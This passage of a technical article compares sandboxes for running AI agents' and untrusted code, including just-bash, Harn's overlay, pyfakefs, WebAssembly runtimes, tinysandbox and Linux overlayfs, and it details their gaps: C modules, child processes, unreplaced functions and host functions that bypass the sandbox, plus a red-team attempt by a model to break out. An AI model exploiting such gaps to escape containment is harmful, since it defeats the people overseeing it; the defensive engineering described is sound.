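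The main defence is that the interpreter reads a shell script as data and never passes it to the JavaScript engine as code. In case a bug lets a script run JavaScript anyway, just-bash also blocks certain JavaScript functions while the script runs: those that turn text into code, reveal environment variables or end the process. The developers rate this second layer as only moderately hard to bypass. For example, code that obtained a reference to a function before it was blocked can still use it. On Node.js versions before 20.6, one way of loading new code also remains open.

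JavaScript itself creates another danger, called *prototype pollution*. Most JavaScript objects inherit properties from a shared object, their prototype. If the interpreter stored a script's variables as ordinary properties, a variable with a chosen name might alter the prototype and, with it, objects throughout the application. just-bash prevents this by keeping such names in structures that have no prototype. The developers note that this protection depends on all new code following this practice, and they rate it lower than the other main defences.

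Network access is off by default, and `curl`, the usual command for fetching web pages, does not exist until the application configures access. A developer can then list the addresses that scripts may reach, and just-bash checks every redirect against that list. It allows only requests that fetch data by default. It can also add a password or access token to a request after the request has left the sandbox, so the secret is never exposed to the script. The interactive shell that comes with the source code, however, has full internet access unless the user turns it off.

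These rules protect confidentiality better than the overlay alone, but not completely. Many projects keep passwords in a `.env` file, and a script under `OverlayFs` can read that file if it is inside the root folder. Even without network access, the script can print the passwords, and an agent's shell output normally goes to the language model, which often runs on another company's servers. `InMemoryFs` avoids this as long as the developer does not copy the file in.

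The threat model covers 22 attack scenarios and lists all but one as blocked. The exception is the optional Python interpreter, a WebAssembly program that is off by default. The developers made these judgments about their own code, and the README still describes just-bash as beta software.

### Limits on a script

To stop endless loops and other kinds of overload, just-bash counts what a script does and ends it with an error when it reaches a limit. The application can change most of these defaults:

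| Resource | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Length of the script | 1 MB |
| Commands in one execution | 10,000 |
| Repetitions of one loop | 10,000 |
| Nested function calls | 100 |
| Length of one piece of text | 10 MB |
| Elements in one array | 100,000 |
| Combined output and error text | 10 MB |
| Open file descriptors | 1,024 |
| One SQLite database query | 5 seconds |

The limits complement each other. Two nested loops of 10,000 iterations each could run their body 100 million times, but the script reaches the command limit long before that. A harmless script can also reach this limit, for example by processing 12,000 files one at a time.

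A limit on the number of commands doesn't stop a single command from running too long. Many programs search text by trying one possible match after another, and with certain patterns the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the text. just-bash instead uses a pattern-matching library called re2js, whose running time grows only in proportion to the text's length.

### Memory inside a shared process

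just-bash is an in-process sandbox, and the README states plainly that everything runs "without VM isolation" and that this adds risk. An attacker who found a way from the shell into JavaScript would have whatever the application has, such as its database connection. In a virtual machine, the same attacker would still have to break out of the machine.

An attacker can exhaust the memory that the interpreter shares with the application without any such flaw. Nearly all of just-bash's limits apply to single objects, such as one piece of text or one array, and none caps total memory use. If 10,000 permitted commands each left a 10 MB file, the files would need 100 GB of memory. The command count resets with every call to `exec`, but files from earlier calls stay in memory. The developers recommend adding a limit on total memory in future work.

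Running out of memory is worse with just-bash than with a shell in a separate process, because Node.js ends the application's whole process when JavaScript's memory is full. If the application serves 50 users, they all lose their sessions and any redirected writes that the application has not yet saved. A program that fills a disk also causes trouble, but the files already on that disk survive.

Processor time is a similar problem because JavaScript normally does one thing at a time, so while a command is calculating, the application cannot respond to anyone else. The developer can give `exec` a signal that cancels the script, but the signal takes effect only between statements. A timer meant to send the signal may not fire until the command has finished. SQLite queries avoid the problem because they run in a separate thread.

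Bashkit, a bash interpreter written in Rust, also runs scripts on an in-memory filesystem and starts no real processes. When a script calls `bash -c`, which normally starts a second shell, Bashkit calls its own interpreter again. It lets scripts create symbolic links but never follows them, while just-bash's overlay refuses symbolic links by default.

Bashkit does more than just-bash to limit memory use. Its *Threat Model* refers to two groups of settings: `ExecutionLimits` restricts what a script does, and `FsLimits` caps the total size of all files, the size of each file and the number of files.

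To cap total size, the filesystem has to keep a running sum of file sizes. Before each write, it subtracts the size of the version being replaced, adds the size of the new one, and refuses the write if the result exceeds the cap. If the cap is 100 MB and the files take up 97 MB, a script can replace a 5 MB file with an 8 MB one, which brings the total to exactly 100 MB, but a 9 MB replacement would fail. The script then gets an error much like a full disk would cause, and the application keeps running.

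The other two caps cover cases that the limit on total size misses. An empty file adds nothing to the total, but its name, permissions and timestamps occupy memory, so a million empty files could still exhaust memory. Appending to a very large file can briefly raise memory use, because the filesystem may hold the old and new versions at the same time.

File quotas don't limit the memory used by a script's variables or by the interpreter itself, so an outer limit remains useful. An older just-bash README acknowledged that the interpreter was not fully robust against scripts designed to overload it, and advised anyone who needed such protection to use operating-system isolation. For example, a developer could run the interpreter in a separate process and have the operating system cap that process's memory. If a script used too much, only that process would end. The *Threat Model* for gbash,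 a similar interpreter written in Go, gives similar advice. Its developers call it alpha software and recommend containers or virtual machines for production work with sensitive data.

Version 0.17.0 of Bashkit can limit the loss of files in a crash by saving the shell's state and filesystem contents as a snapshot, from which the application can resume later. Changes made after the last snapshot are still lost.

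### Programs that just-bash cannot run

just-bash can run only what somebody has rewritten for it. There is no C compiler, and no `npm` or `pip` to install packages. An agent can find a bug with `grep` and correct it with `sed`, but it can't build the project or run most test suites to see whether the correction works. The README refers users who need arbitrary programs to Vercel Sandbox, the company's virtual machine service. just-bash imitates that service's programming interface, so a developer can start with the interpreter and change to a virtual machine later.

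Familiar commands can behave differently under just-bash. Vercel Academy notes that `grep` output does not always match the system version's byte for byte, and tells students to expect to fix one or two tools after switching. Arithmetic also differs, because real bash uses 64-bit integers while just-bash stops at the largest integer JavaScript can represent safely, about 9 quadrillion.

The release notes of just-bash-mcp show how many details a reimplemented shell has to get right. By version 3.1.0, it had adopted fixes that included support for `set -euo pipefail`, a line many shell scripts begin with so that they stop at the first error. Other fixes corrected where error messages go and the handling of spaces inside quotation marks.

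Such differences matter more for an agent than for a person. An agent can try another command when one fails with a clear error, but if a command returns slightly different text, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion about the project and later make a real change based on it.

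## Harn and pyfakefs: file functions replaced inside a language runtime

just-bash keeps scripts off the disk by reimplementing every command, which limits what an agent can run. A developer who needs a complete programming language can keep its *runtime*, the software that runs programs in that language, and replace only the runtime's file functions with versions that write to memory. This needs no second process, no mount and no special privileges. But the process keeps all the rights the operating system gave it, so any file operation that the developer did not replace still acts on the real disk. The result is *partial interception*: the runtime captures some writes and carries out others for real.

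Harn, a programming language for scripts that coordinate AI agents, has an overlay of this kind in its test bench. pyfakefs does something similar for Python programs. Both are meant for testing, not for containing hostile code.

### The overlay in Harn's test bench

An agent script is hard to test because its result depends on the time, the answers of a language model, the output of other programs and the files it finds. Harn's test bench can hold these constant by stopping the clock, playing back recorded model answers and program output, blocking the network, and placing an overlay over a real project folder. In Harn's *test_bench.rs*, the code behind the test command, the script works on the real filesystem unless the user names a folder for the overlay to cover.

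In Harn 0.8.6, *overlay_fs.rs* contains the overlay. Its writable layer is an in-memory table with one entry for each changed path. Each entry holds a file's full contents, a whiteout, or a marker for a new folder. Reads inside the covered folder check this table before the disk, as in just-bash.

The overlay catches only the operations on a fixed list:

| Operation | Version 0.8.6 | Version 0.8.98 |
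|---|---|---|
| Read, write, append | Overlay | Overlay |
| Check whether a file exists, delete, list a folder, create a folder | Overlay | Overlay |
| Copy, rename | Real disk | Overlay |
| Read metadata, such as size and time of last change | Real disk | Real disk |
| Any operation outside the covered folder | Real disk | Real disk |

The developers explain in a comment that operations outside the folder still use the real filesystem so that the runtime's own caches and session records keep working. just-bash instead treats a path outside its root as a missing file. Harn has a separate permission check that can refuse a path but doesn't redirect anything.

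At the end of a run, the overlay compares its table with the disk and lists each changed file as added, modified or deleted. The user can discard the changes or save them as a diff, which shows the old and new lines. The comments suggest applying this diff with `git apply`, but the function that writes it leaves out the line-number headers git needs, so git would probably reject the file.

The overlay also has no conflict check like the one in Alcatraz. It compares its table with the state of the disk at the end of the run, so if Ana edits a file while the code is running, the diff shows her edit as old text to remove.

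### A write followed by a rename

Suppose Ana's folder contains version 1 of a draft, `draft.txt`, and last month's report, `final.txt`. A script writes version 2 to `draft.txt` and then moves that file to `final.txt`. In Harn 0.8.25, `write_file` goes through the overlay, but `move_file` calls the operating system's rename function directly.

| Step | In memory | On Ana's disk | What the script sees |
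|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | `draft.txt` (version 1), `final.txt` (last month) | `draft.txt` (version 1), `final.txt` (last month) |
| Write `draft.txt` | `draft.txt` (version 2) | `draft.txt` (version 1), `final.txt` (last month) | `draft.txt` (version 2), `final.txt` (last month) |
| Move `draft.txt` to `final.txt` | `draft.txt` (version 2) | `final.txt` (version 1) | `draft.txt` (version 2), `final.txt` (version 1) |

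The script should have left a single file, `final.txt`, at version 2. Instead, the draft is still visible to the script after the move, and `final.txt` contains the old text. The real rename has also overwritten last month's report on the disk, and the overlay has no copy of that report.

The summary at the end doesn't show the damage, because it omits `final.txt`, which has no entry in the table. It lists `draft.txt` as an added file, because the table has an entry for it and the disk no longer does. If Ana discards the changes, she also loses version 2 and keeps only version 1, under the wrong name. Without the overlay, the script would still have replaced last month's report, but with the version she wanted.

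If `draft.txt` had been a new file, the accident would have been harmless. `move_file` would have failed with an error because the operating system would have found no file of that name on the disk. The script would have been unable to move a file it could read, which is confusing but easy to notice.

Metadata calls cause errors that are harder to notice. `stat` returns a file's size and the time it was last modified, and after the write in the example it still returns the values for version 1. A build script that compares modification times to decide what to recompile would skip the file the test has just changed.

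### A longer list with new gaps

By version 0.8.98, Harn's developers had added copying and renaming to the overlay. A rename now changes only the table in memory, as in just-bash. In the example, Ana's disk would not change, and the script would see version 2 in `final.txt`. Moving a folder now fails because the overlay tries to read the folder as if it were a file.

Harn 0.8.76 redirects renames, but other functions still bypass the overlay. `walk_dir` lists a folder and everything below it, and `glob` finds files whose names match a pattern. Both search the real disk, so they miss files that exist only in memory and return files that the script has deleted. `mkdtemp` creates a real folder in the host's temporary directory, and anything the script writes there also goes to the real disk unless that directory is inside the covered folder.

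Even an operation on the list can be incomplete. When a script deletes a folder, the overlay stores a whiteout for the folder's path, so later attempts to list the folder correctly fail. But the read function checks for a whiteout only at the exact path it receives, so the script can still read a file inside the deleted folder by its full path. This doesn't harm the host, but a test might pass when it should have failed.

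Harn also tracks the active overlay separately for each thread, so a file function running on another thread would have no overlay and would use the real disk.

Programs that the script starts are outside the overlay. By default they run on the host and read and write real files. A compiler started this way would compile the old source code, because the script's edits exist only in the runtime's memory.

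The test bench offers two alternatives. In replay mode, it looks up the command in a recording and returns the earlier output instead of starting a program. The recording contains the printed text, exit code and elapsed time, but not the files the program wrote, so a replayed compiler can report success without producing any files. The other alternative runs programs that the user has compiled to WebAssembly, a portable binary format. If the user has not supplied a WebAssembly version of a program, the test bench runs the ordinary version on the host.

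### How pyfakefs replaces Python's file functions

Mike Bland wrote pyfakefs at Google, which introduced it across the company in September 2006 and later counted over 20,000 tests using it. It is still in active development, with version 6.0.0 dated 21 December 2025 in its *CHANGES.md*.

Harn's developers could change the file functions in the language itself, but pyfakefs has to replace them from inside a running Python program. It can do this because a name such as `os` in Python is only a label for an object, and each module, or file of Python code, gets its own label when it runs `import os`. *fake_filesystem_unittest* (McGehee, 2015) describes how pyfakefs searches all loaded modules for labels that refer to file-related modules and points them at its own substitutes. When the program then calls `os.remove`, Python follows the label to a function that deletes an entry in memory.

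According to pyfakefs' *Troubleshooting*, the library replaces most file functions in `os` and `os.path`, the `pathlib` module, the built-in `open`, `io.open` and one function in `shutil`. Other standard modules, such as `tempfile`, `glob` and `zipfile`, need no substitutes because they access files only through the replaced functions.

The fake filesystem starts empty except for a temporary directory, so a test that needs real files has to map them in by name. This makes pyfakefs safer than Harn's overlay in one respect, because a program that reads through the replaced functions finds only what the test has supplied. However, Python still loads modules from the real disk because its loader doesn't use the replaced functions.

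### Compiled code, child processes and earlier references

Suppose a shop program writes its orders to `orders.csv` with `open` and also records them in `orders.db` with `sqlite3`, Python's built-in database module. Under pyfakefs, the CSV file stays in memory, but the database goes to the real disk because `sqlite3` is written in C. If the program then checks whether `orders.db` exists, pyfakefs's replacement function checks only the files in memory and returns `False`.

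The developers say they cannot make such modules work without replacing each one entirely. They have partly done this for pandas, a widely used data analysis library. pandas normally reads files with its own C code, but pyfakefs switches it to Python's file functions, so reading CSV and Excel files works, and some of the functions that write them work too.

Whether pyfakefs intercepts a library's file operations can depend on which other packages are installed. The Excel library openpyxl uses lxml if it is installed, and lxml is partly written in C, which can bypass the Python functions that pyfakefs replaces. The same test may therefore run entirely in memory on one developer's computer and use the real disk on another's.

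The replacements also don't apply in child processes, and according to the documentation, `subprocess`, the usual Python module for starting them, can't be used while pyfakefs is active. This also affects libraries that start other programs, such as GitPython, which runs `git`. The developers suggest either substituting a dummy for the process or pausing pyfakefs, starting the process and then resuming. During the pause, every file operation in the test acts on the real filesystem.

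pyfakefs' *Customizing patching* lists the forms of import that the search recognises, including imports under another name and imports of single functions such as `exists`. But if a module opens a file while Python is loading it, before the test starts, the operation goes to the real disk. pyfakefs can reload such modules after making its replacements if the developer lists them.

Objects can also keep references to the original functions. Up to Python 3.10, a `Path` object, which represents a file's location, stored a reference to the filesystem functions in use when the program created it. A `Path` created before the test therefore still used the real filesystem. Python 3.11 removed this reference, which fixed the problem without any change to pyfakefs.

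### HumanEval's guard

OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark, published in 2021, gave language models short programming tasks and ran their solutions against tests. Running the benchmark therefore meant executing thousands of programs that nobody had read. The *harness*, the software that runs the benchmark, included a guard function that disabled some Python functions, such as those for deleting files and killing other processes, and could also limit memory. The guard did not redirect calls, so a solution that called a disabled function failed.

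OpenAI's developers did not consider this guard safe enough. In the README of the *human-eval* harness, they strongly discourage users from running model-generated code outside "a robust security sandbox". They also commented out the line that executes the code so that users would see the warning before enabling execution. All Hands, which develops the coding agent OpenHands, reused the guard in its evaluation code and kept the comment that the function "is NOT a security sandbox".

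EvalScope, a newer framework for running benchmarks, requires a sandbox for HumanEval. Its configuration specifies `python:3.11-slim`, a container image with a small Linux system and Python 3.11. The kernel enforces a container's limits on the whole process, including compiled code and child processes, so these limits don't depend on disabling individual Python functions.

### Why a missing entry matters

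In all three projects, protection depends on a list of functions, and any function missing from it keeps its normal effect. An omission in Harn's overlay can therefore cause the user to lose a file. just-bash also has a list, its table of commands, but a command missing from it fails with the error "command not found", so the user loses only a feature.

Engineers call a system *fail-closed* if it refuses whatever it cannot handle safely, and *fail-open* if it lets such cases through. A project can contain both. Harn's interactive terminal, a separate component, relies on a library that cannot keep the process inside Harn's sandbox, so the developers made the terminal refuse to start whenever a restricted profile is active.

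The list of replaced functions also has to be kept up to date, because each release of a language can add a file function or change an old one. Until somebody updates the list, a new function works on the real disk. The pyfakefs developers recall that Python 3.7 changed how `shutil` works internally, so replacing other functions was no longer enough. Version 6.0.0 of pyfakefs already has some support for an early test version of Python 3.15.

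Sometimes the gaps are deliberate. Materialize's *Module fs* documents an in-memory overlay that intercepts only reads of file contents, while directory listings and file-existence checks still go to the disk. This is reasonable when the overlay's developers control all the code that uses it. It becomes dangerous only if someone assumes from the word "overlay" that it protects the disk.

Even with a complete list, the operating system would not prevent hostile code from undoing the replacement. pyfakefs has to keep the original functions in memory so that it can restore them after the test, and the code under test runs in the same interpreter with the same rights.

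### Tests of trusted code

These weaknesses matter much less in tests. Developers who test their own program know which libraries it uses and can check the documented problems for them. The program isn't written to escape, so a gap usually causes a failed test or a stray file. Replacing the file functions also lets each test start from the same files and leave nothing to clean up, without waiting for a container or virtual machine to start. A redirected write takes little more than a function call and a change to a table in memory.

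A fake filesystem can also create conditions that are hard to set up on a real one. pyfakefs lets a test set the size of the disk, so a developer can check what the program does when space runs out. It can also imitate Windows on a Linux machine to a limited extent, or make a program running as administrator behave as if an ordinary user had started it.

Harn's test bench uses the overlay to make runs reproducible. It can record each successful read, write and deletion, with the file's path and, for reads and writes, the length of the contents and a *hash*, a short code computed from them. The record shows when two runs that ended with identical files wrote them in a different order. Comparing runs this way would be difficult if the first had changed the files that the second starts from.

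Harn has separate protections for agents that work on real projects. It runs commands as real processes under limits that the operating system enforces. It can also hold the agent's own edits in a staging folder on disk instead of in RAM, and the user can then commit or discard all the changes or only selected files. An edit can include the hash of the file version the agent read, and Harn rejects the edit if the file has changed since.

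The staging area also works from a list, capturing edits made with Harn's tools for writing and deleting files. Harn's reading tools show the agent the staged versions, but a test runner is a real process and would presumably read the old files from the project folder. If an agent stages a correction and then runs the tests, they may fail because the correction hasn't reached the disk.

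## WebAssembly runtimes: a filesystem that exists only in memory

Under pyfakefs, the shop program wrote its database to the real disk because `sqlite3` is C code that calls the operating system directly. just-bash also includes SQLite, but according to its README, that version is compiled to WebAssembly and has no access to the real filesystem.

WebAssembly is a set of instructions for an imaginary processor. Developers compile programs to it, including interpreters such as Python's, from C, Rust and other languages. A *WebAssembly runtime* translates these instructions into those of the real processor and runs them. Web browsers and Node.js contain a runtime, and other runtimes, such as Wasmtime, are separate programs.

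### No instruction for a system call

A program compiled to WebAssembly is called a *module*. The runtime gives the module a block of memory, and every address the module uses is a position within that block. If the module tries to read or write past the end, the runtime stops it. A module can therefore run in the same process as a larger application without being able to read the application's variables.

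WebAssembly has no instruction for making a system call. A module can affect the outside only through its *imports*, also called *host functions*, which the surrounding application must supply when it starts the module. If none of these functions opens files on the host, the module cannot open any, whether its author wrote it in Python or C.

Many modules come from Emscripten, a set of tools for compiling C and C++. *PEP 776* (Chatham, 2025), a document on Python's support for Emscripten, describes the output as two files, the module and a JavaScript file that starts it and implements all the system calls, including those for files.

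Suppose a Python interpreter built this way runs `open("/home/ana/list.txt", "a")`. The interpreter calls the C library, which is also inside the module. Instead of making a system call, the library calls an imported JavaScript function, which looks up the path in a table of mounts and passes the operation to the filesystem it finds there. By default this is MEMFS, which keeps all files in memory, as Emscripten's *File System API* explains.

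The statement fails at first because MEMFS has no `/home/ana`. It starts with a few standard folders, such as `/tmp` and `/home/web_user`, and has no base files to read from. If the application creates the folder beforehand, the program can write its line, and `list.txt` in memory contains only "milk". The list on Ana's disk doesn't change.

MEMFS differs from Linux in some details. It treats the program as the owner of every file and ignores attempts to change ownership. If a program sets a file's access and modification times, MEMFS stores only the later of the two. A copying tool that tries to preserve an old modification time may therefore leave the file looking newer than it is, which can cause problems for build scripts.

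Emscripten's developers plan to replace the JavaScript filesystem with WasmFS, which is compiled to WebAssembly and works better with several threads. WasmFS shares memory with the untrusted program, so the program could corrupt the filesystem's data. That might damage the program's own files, but it would not give the program any new imports.

### Filesystems that connect to the real disk

Emscripten includes only MEMFS by default. A developer can add others when building the program:

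| Filesystem | Destination of writes | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| MEMFS | Memory | Everywhere |
| IDBFS | Memory, then the browser's own database when the application synchronises them | Browser |
| WORKERFS | None (read-only) | Browser worker thread |
| PROXYFS | The filesystem of another module | Everywhere |
| NODEFS | A host folder that the application has mounted | Node.js |
| NODERAWFS | The host's disk, without any mount | Node.js |

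Pyodide, a widely used version of Python for Emscripten, can be safe or unsafe for the host's files depending on this choice. In a browser, it unpacks Python packages into MEMFS every time it starts. A script that calls `os.remove("/home/ana/list.txt")` there gets an error because the file does not exist. Pyodide's command-line version instead mounts the whole host filesystem through NODEFS so that developers can use their installed packages, and the same call there deletes Ana's real file.

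Neither version can start ordinary programs. Emscripten does not support `fork`, the system call Unix programs traditionally use to create processes, and Python's modules for threads, multiple processes and network sockets load but do not work. This rules out the child processes that escape pyfakefs, but it also breaks every library that needs child processes. Packages with parts written in C need a special build for Pyodide. Willison notes in *137 posts tagged “webassembly”* that Cloudflare's Python Workers, a hosting service that left preview in September 2026, runs Pyodide in production without working threads or multiple processes.

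### The Python in just-bash

The `python3` command in just-bash is CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly. It is available only if the developer sets `python: true`, because such a large interpreter gives an attacker more code to search for flaws. The JavaScript command is optional for the same reason. It runs in a WebAssembly version of QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, with 64 MB of memory and a default time limit of 10 seconds, or 60 if network access is enabled.

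The isolation of such an interpreter depends largely on how its developers build it. If they leave out NODEFS and NODERAWFS, the program contains no code that connects a path to a host folder, so a script cannot enable that access. They also have to leave out any host function that starts programs or runs JavaScript chosen by the script, since JavaScript under Node.js can open host files directly.

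Restrictions in the Python code above these layers are weaker. Cyera's *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* reports that seven products based on Pyodide applied most of their rules at the Python level, while scripts could still reach the interfaces below it. A lasting fix has to remove that access in the lower layers, where Python code cannot restore it.

A Python script in just-bash also needs access to the files that the shell has created, so just-bash has to pass data between its virtual filesystem and the interpreter. The script's changes end up wherever that filesystem stores them, which is memory with `OverlayFs` and presumably the real disk with `ReadWriteFs`.

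### Copying files in and out

With MEMFS, the application has to supply every file the program needs. It can package files with the program at build time. Emscripten's *File System Overview* explains that the compiled code starts only after these files have loaded. The application can also write files into MEMFS just before a run and read the results afterwards. Willison's *node-pyodide* (2025) demonstrates reading the results with a small Node.js program that runs a Python script in Pyodide and saves the files the script generates in a folder called `output`.

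If the program only produces new files, this is easy. Changes to an existing project take more care because MEMFS has no whiteouts. In the earlier example, an agent edited `prices.csv`, deleted `old.log` and created `total.txt`. Suppose the application copied in the first two files but left out `photo.jpg`, which the agent did not need:

| File | Copied in | In MEMFS after the run | Correct change to Ana's folder |
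|---|---|---|---|
| `prices.csv` | Yes | Edited | Overwrite |
| `old.log` | Yes | Missing | Delete |
| `total.txt` | No | Present | Create |
| `photo.jpg` | No | Missing | None |

Both `old.log` and `photo.jpg` are missing from MEMFS at the end, but only `old.log` should be deleted from the disk. To tell them apart, the application has to keep a list of the files it copied in. If the list also includes a hash of each file, the application can check whether Ana has changed `prices.csv` in the meantime.

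The names of the output files come from untrusted code, so the application must also check that each file stays inside the intended folder. MEMFS supports symbolic links, which the application should not recreate on the real disk without checking where they lead. The application has to finish copying before the process ends or the browser page reloads, because either event erases everything in MEMFS.

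### WASI and its preopened directories

Emscripten's system calls are written in JavaScript, so programs compiled with it normally need a browser or Node.js. *WASI*, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of imports for modules that run in other runtimes. CPython's *Python WebAssembly (WASM) build* lists WASI as a tier 2 supported platform and Emscripten as tier 3, where a lower number means a stronger commitment to keep the platform working.

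A WASI program reaches files through *preopened directories*. Before the program starts, the runtime opens each directory that the user has granted and gives the program a file descriptor for it. To open a file, the program has to supply one of these descriptors and a path relative to that directory. Ana could grant a program her project folder like this:

`wasmtime run --dir /home/ana/shop::/work tidy.wasm`

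The program sees the folder as `/work`. Its requests would have these results:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Read `/work/prices.csv` | Returns the contents of Ana's real file |
| Delete `/work/old.log` | Deletes Ana's real file |
| Read `/work/../notes.txt` | Fails, because the path leaves the granted directory |
| Read `/home/ana/notes.txt` | Fails, because no granted directory contains this path |

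The runtime also refuses to follow a symbolic link inside `/work` that leads out of the folder. But WASI does not redirect changes within the folder, so a program that deletes everything in `/work` empties Ana's project. To protect the project, she could grant a copy of the folder, or the application could grant read-only access to the original. An application can also supply its own versions of the WASI functions that store changes in memory. If it grants no directory, the program cannot access any files on the host.

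In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison describes a WASI-based sandbox for MicroPython, a small version of Python. OpenAI's Codex built the prototype from an experimental WASI port. Willison reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out of the sandbox. This is encouraging, but one model's failed attempts are weak evidence that a more capable attacker would also fail.

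Much larger programs can run this way too. *Edge.js* (Akbary, March 2026) announced a runtime for existing Node.js applications that handles their system calls through WASIX, an extended version of WASI. With full sandboxing, it runs about 30% slower than Node.js, according to heise online's *JavaScript runtime developed with AI*. Without the sandbox it is still 5–20% slower, so WebAssembly accounts for only part of the difference.

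Several WebAssembly runtimes perform similarly, so the choice among them is fairly unimportant. *Performance of WebAssembly runtimes in 2026* (Denis, 2026) compares runtimes on the same cryptographic C code and finds Wasmer fastest, with WAVM, WAMR and Wasmtime close behind. New instructions for arithmetic on large numbers made the code much faster on runtimes that supported them, but most file-handling scripts would gain little from these.

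### Willison's emulated Linux machine

Agents often need programs that nobody has compiled to WebAssembly. These can still run inside a WebAssembly module that emulates an entire computer. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, November 2026) describes three prototypes developed with the research lab Prime Radiant. One uses this approach to run Alpine Linux, a small Linux distribution, inside v86, a PC emulator that runs as WebAssembly in Node.js. The other two use Apple's containers and the emulator QEMU.

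The agent, which can be Claude Code, Codex or a smaller one called Pi, runs on the host and sends its commands to a server on the same machine, which executes them in the emulated Linux. The command for starting Pi turns off its built-in tools, presumably because they would work directly on the host's files.

The emulated machine has no network access by default and can reach only the folders that the user mounts, either read-only or read-write. In Willison's example, the user mounts the current project read-write, so the agent's edits and deletions apply directly to the project. A more cautious user could mount the project read-only and an empty folder read-write, tell the agent to work on a copy in the second folder, and compare the two at the end.

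v86 emulates a 32-bit processor of about the level of a Pentium 4, so software that exists only in a 64-bit version will not run. The README of *v86* also lists single stepping, which debuggers use to execute one instruction at a time, among the missing features. Even so, the choice of programs is much wider than in just-bash. *v86 Sandbox Evaluation*, a separate test of the emulator, lists Node.js 22, Python 3.12 and `git` among the packages available in Alpine.

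The emulator translates the program's machine code into WebAssembly as the program runs, and the runtime then translates the WebAssembly into instructions for the real processor. Long calculations and compilations are therefore likely to be much slower than on the host. v86 can avoid repeating a slow startup by saving the state of a running machine in a file of about 80–100 MB and resuming from it.

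### tinysandbox

*tinysandbox*, a library for Rust and Node.js, runs only partly in WebAssembly. Its shell and most of its commands are Rust code that works on a virtual filesystem, much as just-bash's commands are TypeScript. JavaScript and `jq`, a language for filtering JSON data, run in WebAssembly modules under Wasmtime. The JavaScript module imports none of WASI's file functions. When a script calls `writeFileSync`, a tinysandbox function handles the call and applies the same path checks and quotas as the shell.

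By default, a sandbox has one writable folder, `/workspace`, which is in memory. The application can put files there and read the results without going through the shell. It can also mount a real folder or part of an S3 bucket, but the agent's writes then go to the real folder or bucket. Unlike just-bash's `OverlayFs`, none of these options reads from a real folder while keeping writes in memory. A developer who wants this has to copy the files in or write a custom filesystem.

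The in-memory filesystem can also take copy-on-write snapshots, although only Rust programs can use them so far. An application could take a snapshot before each agent turn and restore it if the turn goes wrong.

The developers say that a simple command such as `echo hello > out.txt` takes microseconds and that an idle sandbox needs only kilobytes of memory. A command can also read part of a file, so it can print the first line of a very large log without loading the rest, whereas just-bash would have to load the whole file.

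The shell supports fewer features than just-bash's. It has no wildcards such as `*.txt` and cannot insert one command's output into another with `$(...)`. JavaScript code cannot use timers, child processes or npm packages. Unsupported features are designed to fail with a clear error.

JavaScript gets 64 MB of memory by default, and a script in an endless loop ends when it reaches its time limit. But the in-memory filesystem has no size limit unless the developer sets one.

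### Trust in the runtime and in host functions

All these sandboxes rely on the runtime to keep a module within its own memory. If a runtime's compiler omitted a necessary address check, a hostile module might be able to change the application's memory and then act with the application's rights. Supporting the whole WebAssembly specification does not prove that a runtime is safe. Willison had AI models write pwasm, an experimental runtime in Python that handles almost all of the specification, but he "wouldn't trust this thing at all".

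Host functions can undermine the isolation even if the runtime has no flaws. tinysandbox lets developers offer their own functions to scripts, such as one that returns a document by name. If that function used the name as a host path without checking it, a script could request any file that the application can read. The application would fetch the file, so the module would not need to access anything outside its own memory.

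When a run exceeds its time limit, tinysandbox refuses new file operations, but a host function that has already started may finish, and tinysandbox does not undo its effects. The developers recommend a separate process for host code that needs a firm boundary. For hostile code from many users, they advise running the whole application without administrator rights and adding operating-system limits or a small virtual machine.

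## Linux overlayfs with its writable layer in RAM

Overlayfs is part of the Linux kernel, so compilers, test runners and `git` can run on it unmodified, without WebAssembly or an emulator. Whoever mounts it chooses where the writable layer goes. If that layer is on tmpfs, programs can use the filesystem like a normal disk, but unmounting the tmpfs discards their changes.

### Setting up the mount

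Besides the lower directory (the base files) and the upper directory (the writable layer), overlayfs needs a *work directory*, an empty folder in which it prepares files. After creating the empty folders `/mnt/ram` and `/mnt/trial`, an administrator could set up an overlay for Ana's project like this:

```
mount -t tmpfs -o size=4G tmpfs /mnt/ram
mkdir /mnt/ram/upper /mnt/ram/work
chown ana /mnt/ram/upper
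mount -t overlay overlay -o lowerdir=/home/ana/shop,upperdir=/mnt/ram/upper,workdir=/mnt/ram/work /mnt/trial
```

The first command creates a tmpfs of at most 4 GB, and the last mounts the merged view at `/mnt/trial`. The `chown` line is easy to forget, but without it root would still own the upper directory, and Ana's programs could not create files at the top level of the project. Brown explains that a merged folder takes its owner and permissions from the upper directory alone.

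The upper and work directories must be on the same filesystem because of how the Linux kernel copies base files, a process called *copy up*. Overlayfs writes the copy to a temporary file in the work directory, at most 1 MB at a time, and then gives the finished file its name in the upper directory in a single step. A filesystem can do this only with its own files. Because naming the file is a single step, other programs never see a partial copy, and if the copy fails, the temporary file disappears.

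The upper directory is an ordinary folder, and the administrator can look inside it while the program runs:

| Action in `/mnt/trial` | Result in `/mnt/ram/upper` |
|---|---|
| Edit `prices.csv` | The complete edited file |
| Delete `old.log` | A device file named `old.log` with the device number 0/0, which serves as the whiteout |
| Create `total.txt` | The new file |
| Delete the folder `dist` and create a new one | A new folder with the attribute `trusted.overlay.opaque` set to `y` |

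To discard everything, the administrator unmounts `/mnt/trial` and then `/mnt/ram`. Unmounting only the overlay leaves the files in the tmpfs, where they keep using memory.

Several overlays can share the same base files as long as each has its own upper and work directories. Two agents could therefore try different solutions to the same problem at once, without a second copy of the project.

### Live systems and bubblewrap

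A *live system* is a version of Linux that starts from a DVD or USB stick without being installed. Its files are in a read-only image, and an overlay with a tmpfs upper directory keeps any programs the user installs and settings they change until the next restart. Container engines also use overlayfs, usually with the writable layer on disk.

bubblewrap, a sandboxing tool for Linux, can set up a temporary overlay without administrator rights. It relies on a *user namespace*, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary user act as administrator within a limited group of processes. Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, a copy of the tool's manual, describes how bubblewrap starts with an empty filesystem on tmpfs and adds the folders the user names. Ana could start a shell like this:

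```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc --unshare-all \
  --overlay-src /home/ana --tmp-overlay /home/ana bash
```

The shell can read the whole host but has no network connection. Its home folder is an overlay at the usual path, `/home/ana`, so deletions there do not affect Ana's real files.

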